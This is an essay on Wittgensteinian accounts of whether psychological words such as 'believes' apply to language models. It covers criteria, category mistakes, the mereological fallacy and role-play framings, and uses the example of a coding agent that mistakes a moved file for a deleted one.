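# Whether language models believe, know and want: Wittgensteinian accounts of how the words apply

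## What is the grammar of a psychological word?

People who work with language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely say that a model knows, believes or wants something. Whether they are right is a question for the philosophy of language as much as for the philosophy of mind. One tradition, which goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), starts from how speakers use words like "believes", including what they apply them to, on what grounds, and what they commit themselves to by doing so. In their introduction to the essay collection *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*, Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) date Wittgenstein's discussion of whether a machine could think to 1933 and note that Alan Turing, whom many regard as the founder of AI, attended his lectures in 1939.

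"Believes", "knows", "wants" and "understands" are psychological words. Everyone learns them first as words for people and animals, and this is their primary use. Saying that someone believes or wants something is called an ascription. The dispute about language models is over how, if at all, such ascriptions apply to software.

### Grammar and language games

Wittgenstein used "grammar" to mean all the rules for using a word meaningfully, not just the word order and endings taught at school. These rules include what speakers can apply the word to, what entitles them to do so and what follows when they do. An article in Philosophy Now compares them to the rules that constrain the king in chess. People use these rules to judge whether someone has spoken meaningfully, and can do so without spelling them out.

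In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein gives the example "One plays patience by oneself". The sentence gives a rule for the word "patience", though it looks like a remark about the habits of card players. Nobody found it out by watching them. If a friend says that she saw three people playing patience against one another, the natural response is to ask which game she really saw. "My neighbour plays patience after supper", by contrast, is an empirical claim that may be false, and anyone can check it by asking the neighbour.

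A rule for using words can look like a statement of fact. For Wittgenstein, "Every rod has a length" records that we call something "the length of a rod" but nothing "the length of a sphere", although it sounds like a very general discovery about rods. "A machine cannot think" can also be read either way, and he denies that it is an empirical statement.

Words have their rules within activities, which Wittgenstein calls language games. In the best-known example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. Someone who could repeat the word but did not know that the call was a reason to fetch something would not have learned its use. Wittgenstein introduced the term in the *Blue Book* for simple ways of using signs, like those children use when they start to talk. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he also uses it for the whole of a language together with the actions that go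 with it, and his examples include giving orders, reporting an event and speculating about one. He adds that new language games appear while others fall out of use, so grammar changes over time.

### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein calls the grounds for applying a word criteria if they belong to its meaning and symptoms if they do not. His example is angina, by which he means the throat disease. Suppose medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says that a man has angina because she found the bacillus in his blood is giving a criterion, and "a man with this bacillus has angina" is close to a definition. If she says it because his throat is inflamed, she is giving a symptom. Doctors have learned from experience that inflamed throats go with the disease, so "a man with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis, which further cases could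 overturn.

Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* uses a football match to distinguish a criterion from a sign. The criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play. Somebody in the street outside can tell from a roar in the stadium that the home team has scored, but the word "goal" doesn't mean a roar.

With psychological words, behaviour plays the role of the bacillus. People learn to say "he has toothache" of someone who, for instance, holds his cheek. Wittgenstein imagines that a red patch turns out to appear on the cheek whenever this happens. A speaker could then say "he has toothache" because she sees the patch, and if challenged she could cite past cases in which the patch and the behaviour occurred together. If someone challenged her about the cheek-holding too, and kept on, she would run out of past cases to cite and reach what Wittgenstein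 calls conventions. This is also why he thinks that explaining one's criterion for another person's toothache explains what the word means.

Wittgenstein warns in the same pages against making too much of this and expecting a checklist for belief. Most people, if asked which phenomenon is the criterion of a disease and which is a symptom, could answer only by making an arbitrary decision, and doctors get along perfectly well without making one. Ordinary words mostly lack sharp boundaries, and he thinks they are no worse for it. Criteria also change. Hertzberg gives the example of death, for which some countries have moved the legal criterion from the heart to the brain. He also thinks the angina passage has influenced later debate in ways that Wittgenstein's own practice does not justify. By his count, 21 of the 41 remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* that contain the word "criterion"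 use it in a question, usually to get the reader to notice when she would say something. He also counts 39 in which the criteria concern something that speakers attribute to persons.

Scholars still disagree about what follows when a criterion is met. Wawrzyniak (2015), in *Miejsce i rola kryteriów w filozofii Wittgensteina* ("The place and role of criteria in Wittgenstein's philosophy"), argues against the reading of P. M. S. Hacker, a leading commentator. Wawrzyniak holds that meeting the criteria both justifies the claim that something is so and settles that the expression has an application at all. The disagreement matters most where the usual criteria are missing. If criteria only justify claims, a claim made without them lacks support, but if they also settle whether the word has an application, it may be unclear whether the speaker has claimed anything.

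### What belongs to the grammar of "believes"

A woman looks at the sky, says "It's going to rain" and brings in the washing. Her husband tells a neighbour that she believes it will rain. He is talking about her, not her brain or her soul. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what has an opinion and answers with a named person, "Mr. N.N. for example". He thinks this answer is correct but unenlightening, and moves on to questions he considers deeper: what people treat as criteria for someone's holding an opinion, and when they say that someone has reached or changed one.

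The husband's grounds are what his wife says and does. He need not suppose that a particular thought is passing through her mind. Wittgenstein observes that when he sat down on his chair he of course believed it would hold him, though the idea of its collapsing never occurred to him. At other times believing does involve thought and even struggle, as when someone keeps her faith in a friend in spite of everything he does. For a different kind of case, Wittgenstein asks what it is to believe Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He sets aside any feeling of certainty and looks at where the belief leads, for instance to a search for a proof, and then at what the searching consists in.

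These cases have no single ingredient in common. The *Blue Book* makes the same point about expecting a guest for tea between four and half past four. The host may look at her diary, lay the table for two, wonder whether the guest smokes and grow impatient, or she may do none of this and still be expecting him. Wittgenstein compares such cases to members of a family, some of whom have the same nose and others the same way of walking. He says that anyone who wants a strict definition of a psychological word is free to draw a boundary, but it will never quite match the way people use the word.

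Grounds are only part of the grammar. An ascription of belief also brings other sentences with it, and these have to make sense if the ascription does:

- She may be mistaken. "She believes it will rain" leaves open whether it will.
- She may change her mind. If she hears a new forecast and puts the umbrella back, her husband will say that she no longer believes it.
- Her belief may show in what she does, and it may explain why she does it. Given that she wants dry washing, it explains why she brought it in.

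Any one of these connections can fail in a particular case. People hide their beliefs, keep them despite the evidence, or lack the strength to act on them. But we can recognise these as failures, and each needs an explanation. Suppose somebody said that she believed it would rain, but that nothing would count as her being wrong or as her giving up the belief, and that it had no bearing on anything she said or did. A listener would have trouble knowing what she was claiming.

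Wittgenstein also stresses surroundings. He doubts that anyone could feel ardent hope for one second, no matter what came before and after it. Belief may need less around it than hope does, but the husband too relies on a stretch of his wife's life and would learn little from a single movement seen in isolation.

Unlike "chews" and "runs", "believes" also works differently in the first person. The husband can say "She believes it's raining, but it isn't", and he may well be right. She cannot sensibly say "I believe it's raining, but it isn't", even though both halves could be true of her together. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed this oddity, and Wittgenstein named it Moore's paradox. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he argues that "I believe it's raining" is used like "It's raining", so the speaker takes back in the second half what she asserted in the first. The oddity disappears in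 the past tense, where "I believed it was raining, but it wasn't" is an ordinary admission of error. The grounds differ as well. The husband judges what she believes from her words and conduct, but she doesn't work out her own belief by listening to herself talk. Philosophers call a first-person utterance of this kind an avowal, because it expresses a state and is not a report based on self-observation.

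### Bare model, chat system, agent

"Language model" can mean three things, which *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) arranges in order of sophistication. The simplest is the bare model, the trained network alone. It is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" would get a high probability. The function does nothing more until another program uses it. The second is a chat system, which is a bare model inside such a program. One loop picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. A second loop alternates turns between the user and the system. ChatGPT, strictly speaking, is an application built around a model. The third is an agent, a system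 that also acts through tools. Some of the text the model produces is a command, for example to open a file, fetch a web page or run code. The surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, so what the model produces next depends on that result.

### The missing file

Suppose a software engineer has a coding agent working on a project that uses a file called report.csv. The agent lists the folder's contents, and report.csv is not in the list. It writes that the file seems to have been deleted and starts to rebuild it. The engineer, following the log, says to a colleague, "It thinks the file has been deleted."

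The colleague understands the sentence, in which "thinks" means "believes". She might answer, "Then it's wrong, I moved the file this morning", and stop the agent before it does any harm. Philosophers can agree on all of these events, including how useful the engineer's remark was, and still disagree about what kind of remark it was.

Wittgenstein's writings do not settle whether psychological words apply to machines. According to *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024), Wittgenstein at first treated talk of thinking machines as a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number, but his later remarks are more ambivalent. So his readers have split, and some use his work to argue against artificial intelligence while others take it as an inspiration for the field. People who start from grammar can reach three verdicts on the engineer's sentence.

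One verdict is that she has made a category error. She has applied "thinks" to a kind of thing it cannot meaningfully describe, so her sentence is senseless rather than false. On this verdict, "It doesn't think the file has been deleted" is senseless too, and no inspection of the agent could show which of the two sentences is right.

According to another verdict, she makes sense but uses "thinks" figuratively or in a secondary sense. If the sentence is a metaphor, she could make her point in other terms, such as by describing what the agent wrote and what it is likely to do next. If she is using the word in a secondary sense, no other words would express her point, though only someone who already knows how to use "thinks" about people could make or understand the remark. Either way, she is not saying about the agent what she would say about a colleague who had looked in the folder and drawn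 the same conclusion.

The remaining verdict is that she speaks literally, because "thinks" has been legitimately extended to a new kind of case. Some of the word's old connections hold there and others have changed, but her sentence is true or false like any other ascription. Someone who takes this view has to say which connections still hold, including whether the agent can be mistaken about the file in the way a person can, and what would count as its changing its mind.

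## Is it a category error to say that a language model believes something?

When the engineer says of her coding agent, "It thinks the file has been deleted", a colleague may object, "No, it found the file an hour ago." They disagree about what the agent thinks, and they can settle it by looking at the log. Another colleague may object, "It's software. It can't think anything." If he means that she has made a category error, he is claiming that her words, put together in this way, give her and the first colleague nothing to disagree about.

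### The visitor to Oxford and the colour of the number 3

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) made the idea of a category mistake famous in *Descartes' myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*. He imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor thinks the University is another institution like these, when "the University" is a word for how all of them work together. More sightseeing won't help him, because he has to learn how people use the word. In another example, a newcomer to cricket learns who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

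Ryle was mainly concerned with mistakes that competent speakers make. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*, a reference article on the book, describes his worry that people who apply terms correctly in familiar situations will mix up terms of different orders when they think abstractly. He thought that philosophers had done this with "mind". He traces the doctrine that a person has a mind as well as a body chiefly to Descartes, and objects that it treats the mind as one more thing beside the body, like treating a university as one more building beside its colleges.

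Ryle was not writing about machines, but his argument gives little support to a critic who looks through a language model's parameters, finds only arithmetic, and concludes that the model has no beliefs. A surgeon wouldn't find beliefs inside a person either. The critic makes the same mistake as Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who has seen the colleges and still asks where the University is.

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein contrasts "Is it possible for a machine to think?" with a question someone might have asked a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. That person knew what a liquefied gas would be and lacked only the machine. Wittgenstein says the trouble with the question about thinking is that "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, not that we don't yet know a machine that could do the job. He compares it to asking whether the number 3 has a colour, and he adds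 a follow-up question: what colour could it be, given that it has none of the colours we know? Anyone who asks this assumes that there is an answer to find and that we just can't imagine it.

If it is a category error to say that a language model believes something, as it is to say that the number 3 is green, then making the model larger or better engineered would not bring it any closer to having beliefs.

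But Wittgenstein writes only that the sentence "seems somehow" nonsensical, and he is discussing where personal experience fits into the physical world. The other verbs he mentions are "perceives" and "wishes". He doesn't specifically discuss belief in the passage, and belief need not involve any experience, as the example of the man sitting down on his chair showed.

### The later remarks

Wittgenstein returned to the subject in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he no longer relies on the example of the number 3 in the same way. In section 281 he writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being", that it has sensations, sees, is blind, hears, is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious. Mollema's *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature* (2024) makes this sentence central to a discussion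 of chatbots.

A few lines further on in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. He says one might as well ascribe them to a number. But when the reader looks at a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes, because pain now seems able to get a foothold. Ascribing sensations to a number still makes no sense. But the stone and the fly differ in how they behave, and behaviour comes in degrees, so Wittgenstein speaks of a transition "from quantity to quality".

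In sections 359 and 360, Wittgenstein considers whether a machine could think or be in pain. He asks whether we should call the human body such a machine, and says that it "surely comes as close as possible to being such a machine". An imagined speaker protests that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein doesn't count this as an empirical statement. He replies that "we only say" of a human being, or of "what is like one", that it thinks. He adds that we also say this of dolls, and no doubt of spirits, and tells the reader to look at the word "to think" as a tool.

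Wittgenstein's "we only say" may set a limit, so that someone who applies the word to a machine breaks a rule, or it may describe how people spoke in the 1940s. "What is like one" leaves open how closely, and in what respect, a thing has to resemble a human being. The examples of dolls and spirits make it even harder to find a strict prohibition, since people already use the word for things other than living beings, even if Wittgenstein treats the doll's pain as a secondary use.

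Penco divides Wittgenstein's readers into antagonists of artificial intelligence and compatibilists. He counts Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Shanker among the antagonists. Dreyfus held that nobody can program a form of life, meaning the shared human activities and reactions in which language has its place. Shanker argues that calculating is normative, meaning that there is a right and a wrong way to go on, and that a mechanical account of the mind cannot accommodate this. Compatibilists cite other passages. Wittgenstein called thinking "the activity of operating with signs", which sounds rather like a description of a computer. He later said that "thinking" is a fluid concept and that we have to look at each case of operating with symbols separately. Xu, a compatibilist, replies that Shanker's criticism applies to the older kind of AI but not to networks that learn from examples.

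Part of the disagreement is over whether Wittgenstein held one view throughout. Shanker reads the remarks as expressing a single view. Penco, who sides with the compatibilists, thinks that Wittgenstein slowly changed his mind after Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The texts fit Penco's reading better, at least on this point, because a comparison with the colour of a number doesn't allow for degrees of likeness, and the later remarks depend on likeness. The texts make it difficult to cite Wittgenstein as having proved that machines can't believe things, though they don't show that he came to think machines could.

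### Casey's argument

An antagonist needs an argument, then, as well as a quotation. Casey (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Wittgenstein*, reconstructed one from section 360. In Penco's summary it runs as follows:

1. We are entitled to say "thinks" only of human beings and of what is sufficiently like a human being.
2. Machines are not sufficiently like human beings.
3. Therefore we cannot say of machines that they think.

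Casey himself saw the argument's weak point, which is that if step 2 is about the machines that exist now, so is step 3. In the same way, a seventeen-year-old can't join a club that admits only adults, but it doesn't follow that he can never join. Showing that a thinking machine is impossible requires a stronger step 2: "Machines are not, and never could be, sufficiently like human beings."

It is hard to see how anyone could establish that in advance, because the premise covers machines that nobody has designed yet and "sufficiently like" has no agreed measure. Penco comments that the matter becomes empirical and open to debate. When Casey wrote, no machine could read a folder listing, draw a conclusion from it in English and drop the conclusion when someone corrected it. The engineer's agent does all of this. That may not make the agent sufficiently like her colleague, but it shows that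 step 2 depends on the state of the technology, which has no bearing on whether the number 3 is green.

The claim that machines are by definition never alive is a weak defence of the stronger premise, because Wittgenstein explains resemblance in section 281 as behaving like a living human being, which is not the same as being one. In section 359 he is also willing to compare the human body to a machine. A more promising defence appeals to history and environment, which a builder cannot simply put into a machine. A newly built machine, for example, has no past in which it learned what words are for. Diane Proudfoot argues in *Robots and Rule-following* that Turing cared only about behaviour, while Wittgenstein also cared about history and environment. On her account, it follows that most future computers and robots, and perhaps all of them, will not use language, possess concepts or reason.

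"Most, even all" is still a weaker claim than "never could". Machines can also acquire a history. Among the compatibilists Penco lists, one suggests that our dealings with robots may embed them in our form of life, and another, Sunday Grève, speaks of artificial forms of life. If either is right, machines do not at first meet the condition Proudfoot describes, but they might meet it later.

Step 1 is open to question too. P. M. S. Hacker, whose reading of criteria Wawrzyniak disputed, opens *Men, minds and machines* (1990) with the claim that we can apply a wide range of expressions "literally or primarily" only to human beings and creatures that behave like them. If the words apply literally only to such creatures, every other use is figurative or mistaken. But if they apply primarily to such creatures, there may be other legitimate uses, and step 3 doesn't follow even when step 2 is true.

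### Which other words have to make sense?

*Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test* (Beran 2014) separates the question of whether we could build a machine that passes the Turing test from the question of whether our word "thinking" can apply to machines at all. In the test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Doctors could investigate the inner processes of tuberculosis because everybody already knew what "consumption" was, but Beran thinks we have no equally clear picture of what it would be for a machine to think.

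Beran gets one by looking at related words. We say that parrots speak. Some of them produce whole sentences, and now and then one sentence seems to follow on from the one before. But a parrot could tell a story only if it made sense to ask the bird to sum up the plot, carry on from where it stopped, or go over one part in more detail. That doesn't make sense, so parrots are not storytellers. Since human speech includes the abilities that go into telling a story, Beran concludes that we have less right than we thought to say that parrots speak. Similarly, before we call a machine "thinking", we have to consider what else it must then make sense to say about the machine, and not just whether we can imagine using the word.

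The engineer's remark can go through this test. Several things that she would say about a human colleague who had looked in the folder make sense about the agent as well:

- "It's wrong about the file." She moved the file this morning, and anyone can check.
- "Why does it think that?" Because report.csv wasn't in the listing. That is a reason, though a weak one, since a missing file may only have moved.
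- "That's why it's rebuilding the file." The supposed belief explains what the agent is doing.
- "It's changed its mind." She types that she moved the file, and the agent stops rebuilding and reads the file from its new folder. If it thanked her and carried on rebuilding, she would say that it hadn't taken the point.

With other connected expressions it is hard to know what to say:

- "Does it still think so?" Her colleague goes home for the weekend believing that the file is gone, and he believes it while he is asleep. She closes the agent's session on Friday without correcting it. The log is on the disk and nothing is running. Neither "yes" nor "no" seems right.
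- "It's forgotten." Suppose she did correct it on Friday, and on Monday starts a fresh session with no record of the old one. The agent sees the old listing and makes the same mistake. A person who did this would have forgotten or ignored what she told him. It isn't clear that the agent did either.
- "It's dreading telling the boss." A colleague who thinks he has lost a file may lie awake over it. If the agent writes "I'm sorry", she doesn't wonder how it will sleep.
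- "It wants the file back for its own sake." Beran says that thinking beings act on their own behalf. The agent needs the file for her task, and it is difficult to say what it would be for the agent to have a stake of its own.

Beran also draws on section 361 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines someone saying that a chair is thinking to itself and asks where it does so, in one of its parts or in the air around it. We never feel the need to ask this about a person. But we are tempted to ask whether the agent thinks in the laptop or in a data centre in another country, and Beran takes this temptation as a sign that something is wrong with the way we are talking about it.

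The result is mixed, which is already a problem for the strict charge. None of the words related to "green" apply to the number 3, which can't be pale green or fade in the sun. But when the engineer says that her agent "thinks" something, she can also speak of error, grounds and correction, which are close to the centre of what we use "believes" for. The features that seem to be missing have more to do with how long a belief lasts and how it matters to the believer. Beran himself says only that the parrot's failure weakens our right to say "The parrot is speaking", not that it makes the sentence senseless.

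A defender of the charge can reply that the engineer has shown only that "wrong" and "changed its mind" go naturally with "thinks", and that people use all three expressions about a satnav too. They say that it thinks the car is on the old road, that it is wrong, and that after a minute it changes its mind. If "thinks" is doubtful when applied to software, so are the other two expressions, and they can't show that "thinks" is used properly. This is a fair objection to treating the test as a proof, but it also narrows the charge. Everyone understands a driver who says that the satnav thinks they are on the old road. If the engineer is talking in the same way, she makes sense and is perhaps speaking figuratively, and the charge of category error applies only to someone who takes her words further, for example by feeling sorry for the agent.

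Beran has a deeper reason for doubting that any performance could settle the matter. He denies that we infer from people's talk that they think. Following the philosopher Peter Winch, he holds that we are disposed from the start to treat people as thinking beings, and that this is why we hear their noises as speech. The title "doctor" works differently, because people earn it by passing examinations, and it then makes no sense to ask whether they are *really* doctors. If "thinking" were a title of that sort, nobody could judge that a chatbot had passed the test and still wonder whether it really thinks. But people do wonder, as they did in the 1960s about ELIZA, a simple program that some users took for a person.

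This counts against anyone who would call something a "thinking being" because of a test score. It is less clear that it counts against the engineer. Beran notes that Wittgenstein does allow for criteria when the question is about a particular person's mood, idea or disposition at a particular moment, and "It thinks the file has been deleted" is about something that specific. The engineer could say that she has no view on whether the agent is a thinking being and only wants to stop it overwriting her work. Beran could answer that particular beliefs make sense only in something we already treat as a thinker. Much of the disagreement between those who accept the engineer's sentence and those who reject it is about whether "believes" can apply to something we don't already treat as a thinker.

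### Senseless or false

People who say that language models have no beliefs often confuse the complaint that attributing beliefs to them is false with the complaint that it makes no sense. In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein lists "sees" next to "is blind", and "hears" next to "is deaf". A stone doesn't see, but it isn't blind either. If it makes no sense to apply a word to a thing, it also makes no sense to apply its opposite, or to ask or guess whether the word applies. So a critic who holds that "The agent believes the file is gone" is senseless must say the same of its denial, of "Does it believe that?" and of "There's a one in three chance that it does."

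Most critics who deny that language models have beliefs want to appeal to evidence, which the charge of category error rules out. Suppose a critic argues that a language model has no beliefs because it contradicts itself from one conversation to the next. That is a reason to think the ascription is false. It implies that a more consistent model would have a better claim to belief, and researchers can measure consistency. The critic may well be right, but he has granted that the ascription makes sense, so he is not charging anyone with a category error. Nor can he say both that the ascription is nonsense and that the evidence is against it, because there can be evidence against a claim only if the claim has a meaning.

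Someone who says "Language models don't have beliefs" may mean that ascribing beliefs to them is false or that it is a category error, and the wording won't always show which. "The number 3 has no colour" looks like a denial, but people use it to state a rule about colour words, and the sentence about language models can be used in the same way. We can find out by asking the critic what would have to be different for a model to have beliefs. If he mentions a better memory, a body or a longer history, he thinks the ascription is false of current models. If he says that he wouldn't know what he was describing, he thinks it is a category error. Proudfoot argues from what our concepts require, but she names things that machines lack, so her conclusion is closer to "false".

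In section 282 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether it is false or nonsensical to say that a pot talks. He doesn't treat this as a simple choice, and goes on to ask whether we have a clear picture of the circumstances in which we would say it. He also remarks that a nonsense poem isn't nonsense in the same way as a child's babbling. The engineer has a clearer picture of the circumstances than someone who says that a pot talks, because she can describe when she would say that the agent thinks the file has been deleted and when she would take it back.

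The best defence of the charge also comes from Wittgenstein. In section 350 he imagines someone explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" as meaning that it is the same time there as it is here when it is 5 o'clock. The explanation fails because nobody has settled when to call a time on the sun "the same" as a time here. A critic can say that the engineer makes the same mistake with "thinks", because she knows what it is for a colleague to think that a file is gone and assumes that the agent is in the same state, without noticing that nobody has settled what "the same" means for software. This is a good objection to explaining the agent's belief as the same thing that people have. It is weaker against someone who explains it by pointing to the listing, the rebuilding and the correction, because she has said how she decides that the word applies. Astronomers could likewise agree on a way to tell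 the time on the sun, and the sentence would then make sense.

### "Not yet"

Mollema's verdict on chatbots built on language models has the same kind of time limit. Mollema accepts that these systems take part convincingly in what he calls digital language-games, such as chatting, where bodies hardly matter. But he thinks users are misguided when they take something that produces language for a language user and credit it with the life and psychology that normally come with using language. He prefers to compare chatbots to the "literature machine" that the novelist Italo Calvino imagined in a 1967 lecture, which recombines words until a combination has an effect on a human reader.

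Mollema argues that the machine does not keep itself going as a living thing does. The paper takes this idea from work by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston on "mortal computers", systems whose software and hardware are inseparable and which have to maintain themselves against breakdown. Mollema also argues that psychological words belong to the stories we tell about whole living creatures, so it is a mistake to apply them even to a brain. Mollema therefore considers it nonsensical to ascribe emotions or thoughts to present-day chatbots, says people should actively resist doing so, and answers "not yet" to the question of when we should treat AI as human.

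Those two words set the view apart from the *Blue Book* comparison, since nobody would say that the number 3 isn't green yet. Mollema claims that the words have a use only if certain facts hold, and that those facts don't hold. A view like this is coherent, as the example of the time on the sun shows. The difficulty is with the facts Mollema picks. Long before anyone knew about metabolism, people said that their neighbours and dogs believed things, and they based this on what the neighbours and dogs did. So Mollema would have to show that self-maintenance affects our grounds for ascribing beliefs. That is plausible for anger and love, the paper's main examples, because an angry animal has something to protect. It is much less obvious why being wrong about where a file is should require a body that can die.

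Mollema also considers the accusation of "Wittgensteinian chauvinism", which means appealing to ordinary language to hold back changes that technology brings about. Mollema replies that language games shift all the time, so nobody has a fixed position to defend. That is true, but it makes it harder to tell people who now talk about chatbots in psychological terms that they are talking nonsense, because they take part in these language games too, and their talk may be one of the shifts.

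Beran, too, thinks the answer could change, but only if the language changes. He points out that it was once absurd to speak of people flying, because only birds, angels and the like could fly. It stopped being absurd when aircraft arrived and people began to talk differently. No inventor could have brought this about by decree, and he thinks no programmer can do it for "thinks". Until usage changes, a machine that passes the Turing test has shown only that it can pass the test. He expected the new way of talking to start among specialists, whose vocabulary changes faster than everyone else's. He also expected it to spread more slowly than talk of flying did, because it is easier to show that a person is in the air than that a machine is thinking.

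## What is said to believe: the model, the system or a character?

When a husband says "She believes it will rain", it is clear who "she" is. The same woman looked at the sky, said it would rain and brought in the washing, and he will tell her if the forecast changes. With the engineer's coding agent, there are several candidates. A program fetched the folder listing, a network calculated which words were likely to come next, the words read like a careful assistant's, and the program is now writing a new file. "It" in "It thinks the file has been deleted" could refer to the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training), to this one running session, to the whole agent with its tools, or to the character whose voice the engineer hears in the log.

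Whether it is right to speak of belief may depend on whether the subject is the model, the system or a character. Saying that a long list of numbers thinks something may be a category error, while saying it of a character may be as harmless as saying that Othello thinks his wife is unfaithful. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that someone who treats such talk as a useful fiction still has to say which processes and outputs belong to the same mind.

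### The brain and the person

Neuroscientists often write that the brain believes, guesses or decides. Francis Crick, for example, wrote that what you see is what your brain believes is there. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), P. M. S. Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to say of a part of a person what makes sense only of the person. In a passage that Mollema quotes, they describe the words misused in this way as covering "cognitive, cogitative, perceptual and volitional capacities", which include much more than believing.

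Bennett and Hacker argue from the grounds for using such words. The woman's brain doesn't look at the sky, bring in the washing or take back a remark, so nothing it does could be a ground for saying that it believes anything. They conclude that "Her brain believes it will rain" is senseless, and so is its denial. They accept that she couldn't believe anything without a brain. A clock can't keep time without its spring either, but we say that the clock keeps time, not the spring.

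The name "mereological" is a little misleading, because the same word often applies to both a part and the whole. A man can be sunburnt, and so can his nose. If "believes" doesn't apply to the brain, it is because the criteria for using the word lie in how the whole person behaves.

Bennett and Hacker argue that neuroscientists who say they use "believes" in a new, technical sense tend to go on drawing conclusions that only the ordinary sense supports. For example, a scientist may call a pattern of cells a "map" because it corresponds to points in the visual field. This is harmless, but the scientist may then suppose that the brain consults the map, and consulting a map requires someone who can read it.

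Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), which also contains Bennett and Hacker's response. Dennett had himself distinguished explanations of what a person does from explanations of what goes on in her parts, and he agrees that it would be a mistake to attribute beliefs in the full sense to a brain region. But he thinks researchers have discovered that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing and deciding to make it worth extending those words to them. On his account, the parts have a reduced kind of belief, and their own parts have a still more reduced kind, down to mechanisms so simple that nobody is tempted to use the word. He also complains that Bennett and Hacker declare what people can sensibly say without checking what they do say.

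Bennett and Hacker can answer that if a word doesn't apply to a thing at all, it doesn't apply in a reduced sense either, just as the number 3 can't be slightly green. This works only if they have already shown that psychological words don't apply to the brain, as color words don't apply to numbers, and Dennett's point is that likeness to a person comes in degrees. Wittgenstein's later remarks on likeness give Dennett some support, though they are about whole creatures such as the fly.

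Searle objects that Bennett and Hacker confuse our grounds for ascribing a state with the state itself. We tell that a man is in pain from his behaviour, but the pain is a conscious experience, which Searle thinks is caused by the brain and occurs in it. His reply is more convincing for pain than for beliefs like the one about the chair. It also doesn't support crediting software with beliefs, because Searle has long argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind.

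### A network without a person

Attributing beliefs to the network inside the coding agent seems open to the same criticism as attributing them to the brain. The network can't open the folder, write the new file or stop after a correction without the surrounding program. The engineer's correction also leaves the network's weights as they were, so a belief that consisted in the weights alone could not have changed.

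Suppose, too, that a colleague has a second session open on the same project and has told the agent there where the file went. The first session keeps rebuilding the file while the second reads it from the new folder, and both use the same network. If the beliefs belonged to the network, it would believe at the same moment that the file had been deleted and that it hadn't. If they belong to the two sessions, this is no more puzzling than two people disagreeing. The difficulty doesn't arise with brains, because each person has her own.

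The argument carries over until we apply the word to the whole instead of the part, as it requires. A neuroscientist can say that the woman believes it will rain, since nobody disputes that people have beliefs. But if an engineer says that the agent thinks the file has been deleted, that sentence is itself in dispute. Hacker would reject it too. Yet if "thinks" doesn't apply to the agent, then someone who says the network thinks hasn't taken a word that belongs to a whole and applied it to a part. Hacker's objection to the agent must then be that it isn't sufficiently like a human being, which is Casey's argument and has the same difficulties.

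So Bennett and Hacker give the engineer a reason not to say that the weights think the file is gone, but no additional reason to stop saying that the agent thinks so.

### A character that the system plays

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, published in Nature, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose a different bearer of beliefs and wants, the character that a chat system plays. Such a system usually starts from text that the user never sees, which introduces a conversation between a user and, say, a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, and may include sample dialogue. The network continues the text in a way that fits its training data, and the most plausible continuation is what an assistant of that kind would say. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the system as playing the part of the assistant. They think we can then use "believes" and "wants" for the part without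 crediting the system with human characteristics that it lacks.

They give the example of a system whose training data ends before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When asked who the current champions are, it answers "France", who won in 2018. On their account, the system is playing a character who tries to tell the truth and has the beliefs of a well-informed person in 2018, but it doesn't literally believe the answer itself. In the same way, the coding agent would be playing an assistant who has looked in the folder and thinks the file is gone.

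The account also suggests a test. The engineer can have the system produce its reply many times from the same log. If it writes "deleted" almost every time, its error is the counterpart of an honest mistake. If it writes in one reply that the file was deleted, in another that someone renamed it, and in a third that it never existed, it is making things up. A character who lies may be as consistent as one who is honestly mistaken, so Shanahan and colleagues suggest asking the same question in different contexts. For example, a dishonest car dealer has to lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can compare his answers and detect the lies.

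Regenerating a reply also shows why "the character" is a simplification. A person who says she has thought of an object in a game of twenty questions has one in mind, but a chat system that says so may not have settled on anything. When the player gives up, the system names an object that fits all its replies, but if he regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues think that the system's role is unsettled in the same way. In their view, it keeps a range of characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on, more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script.

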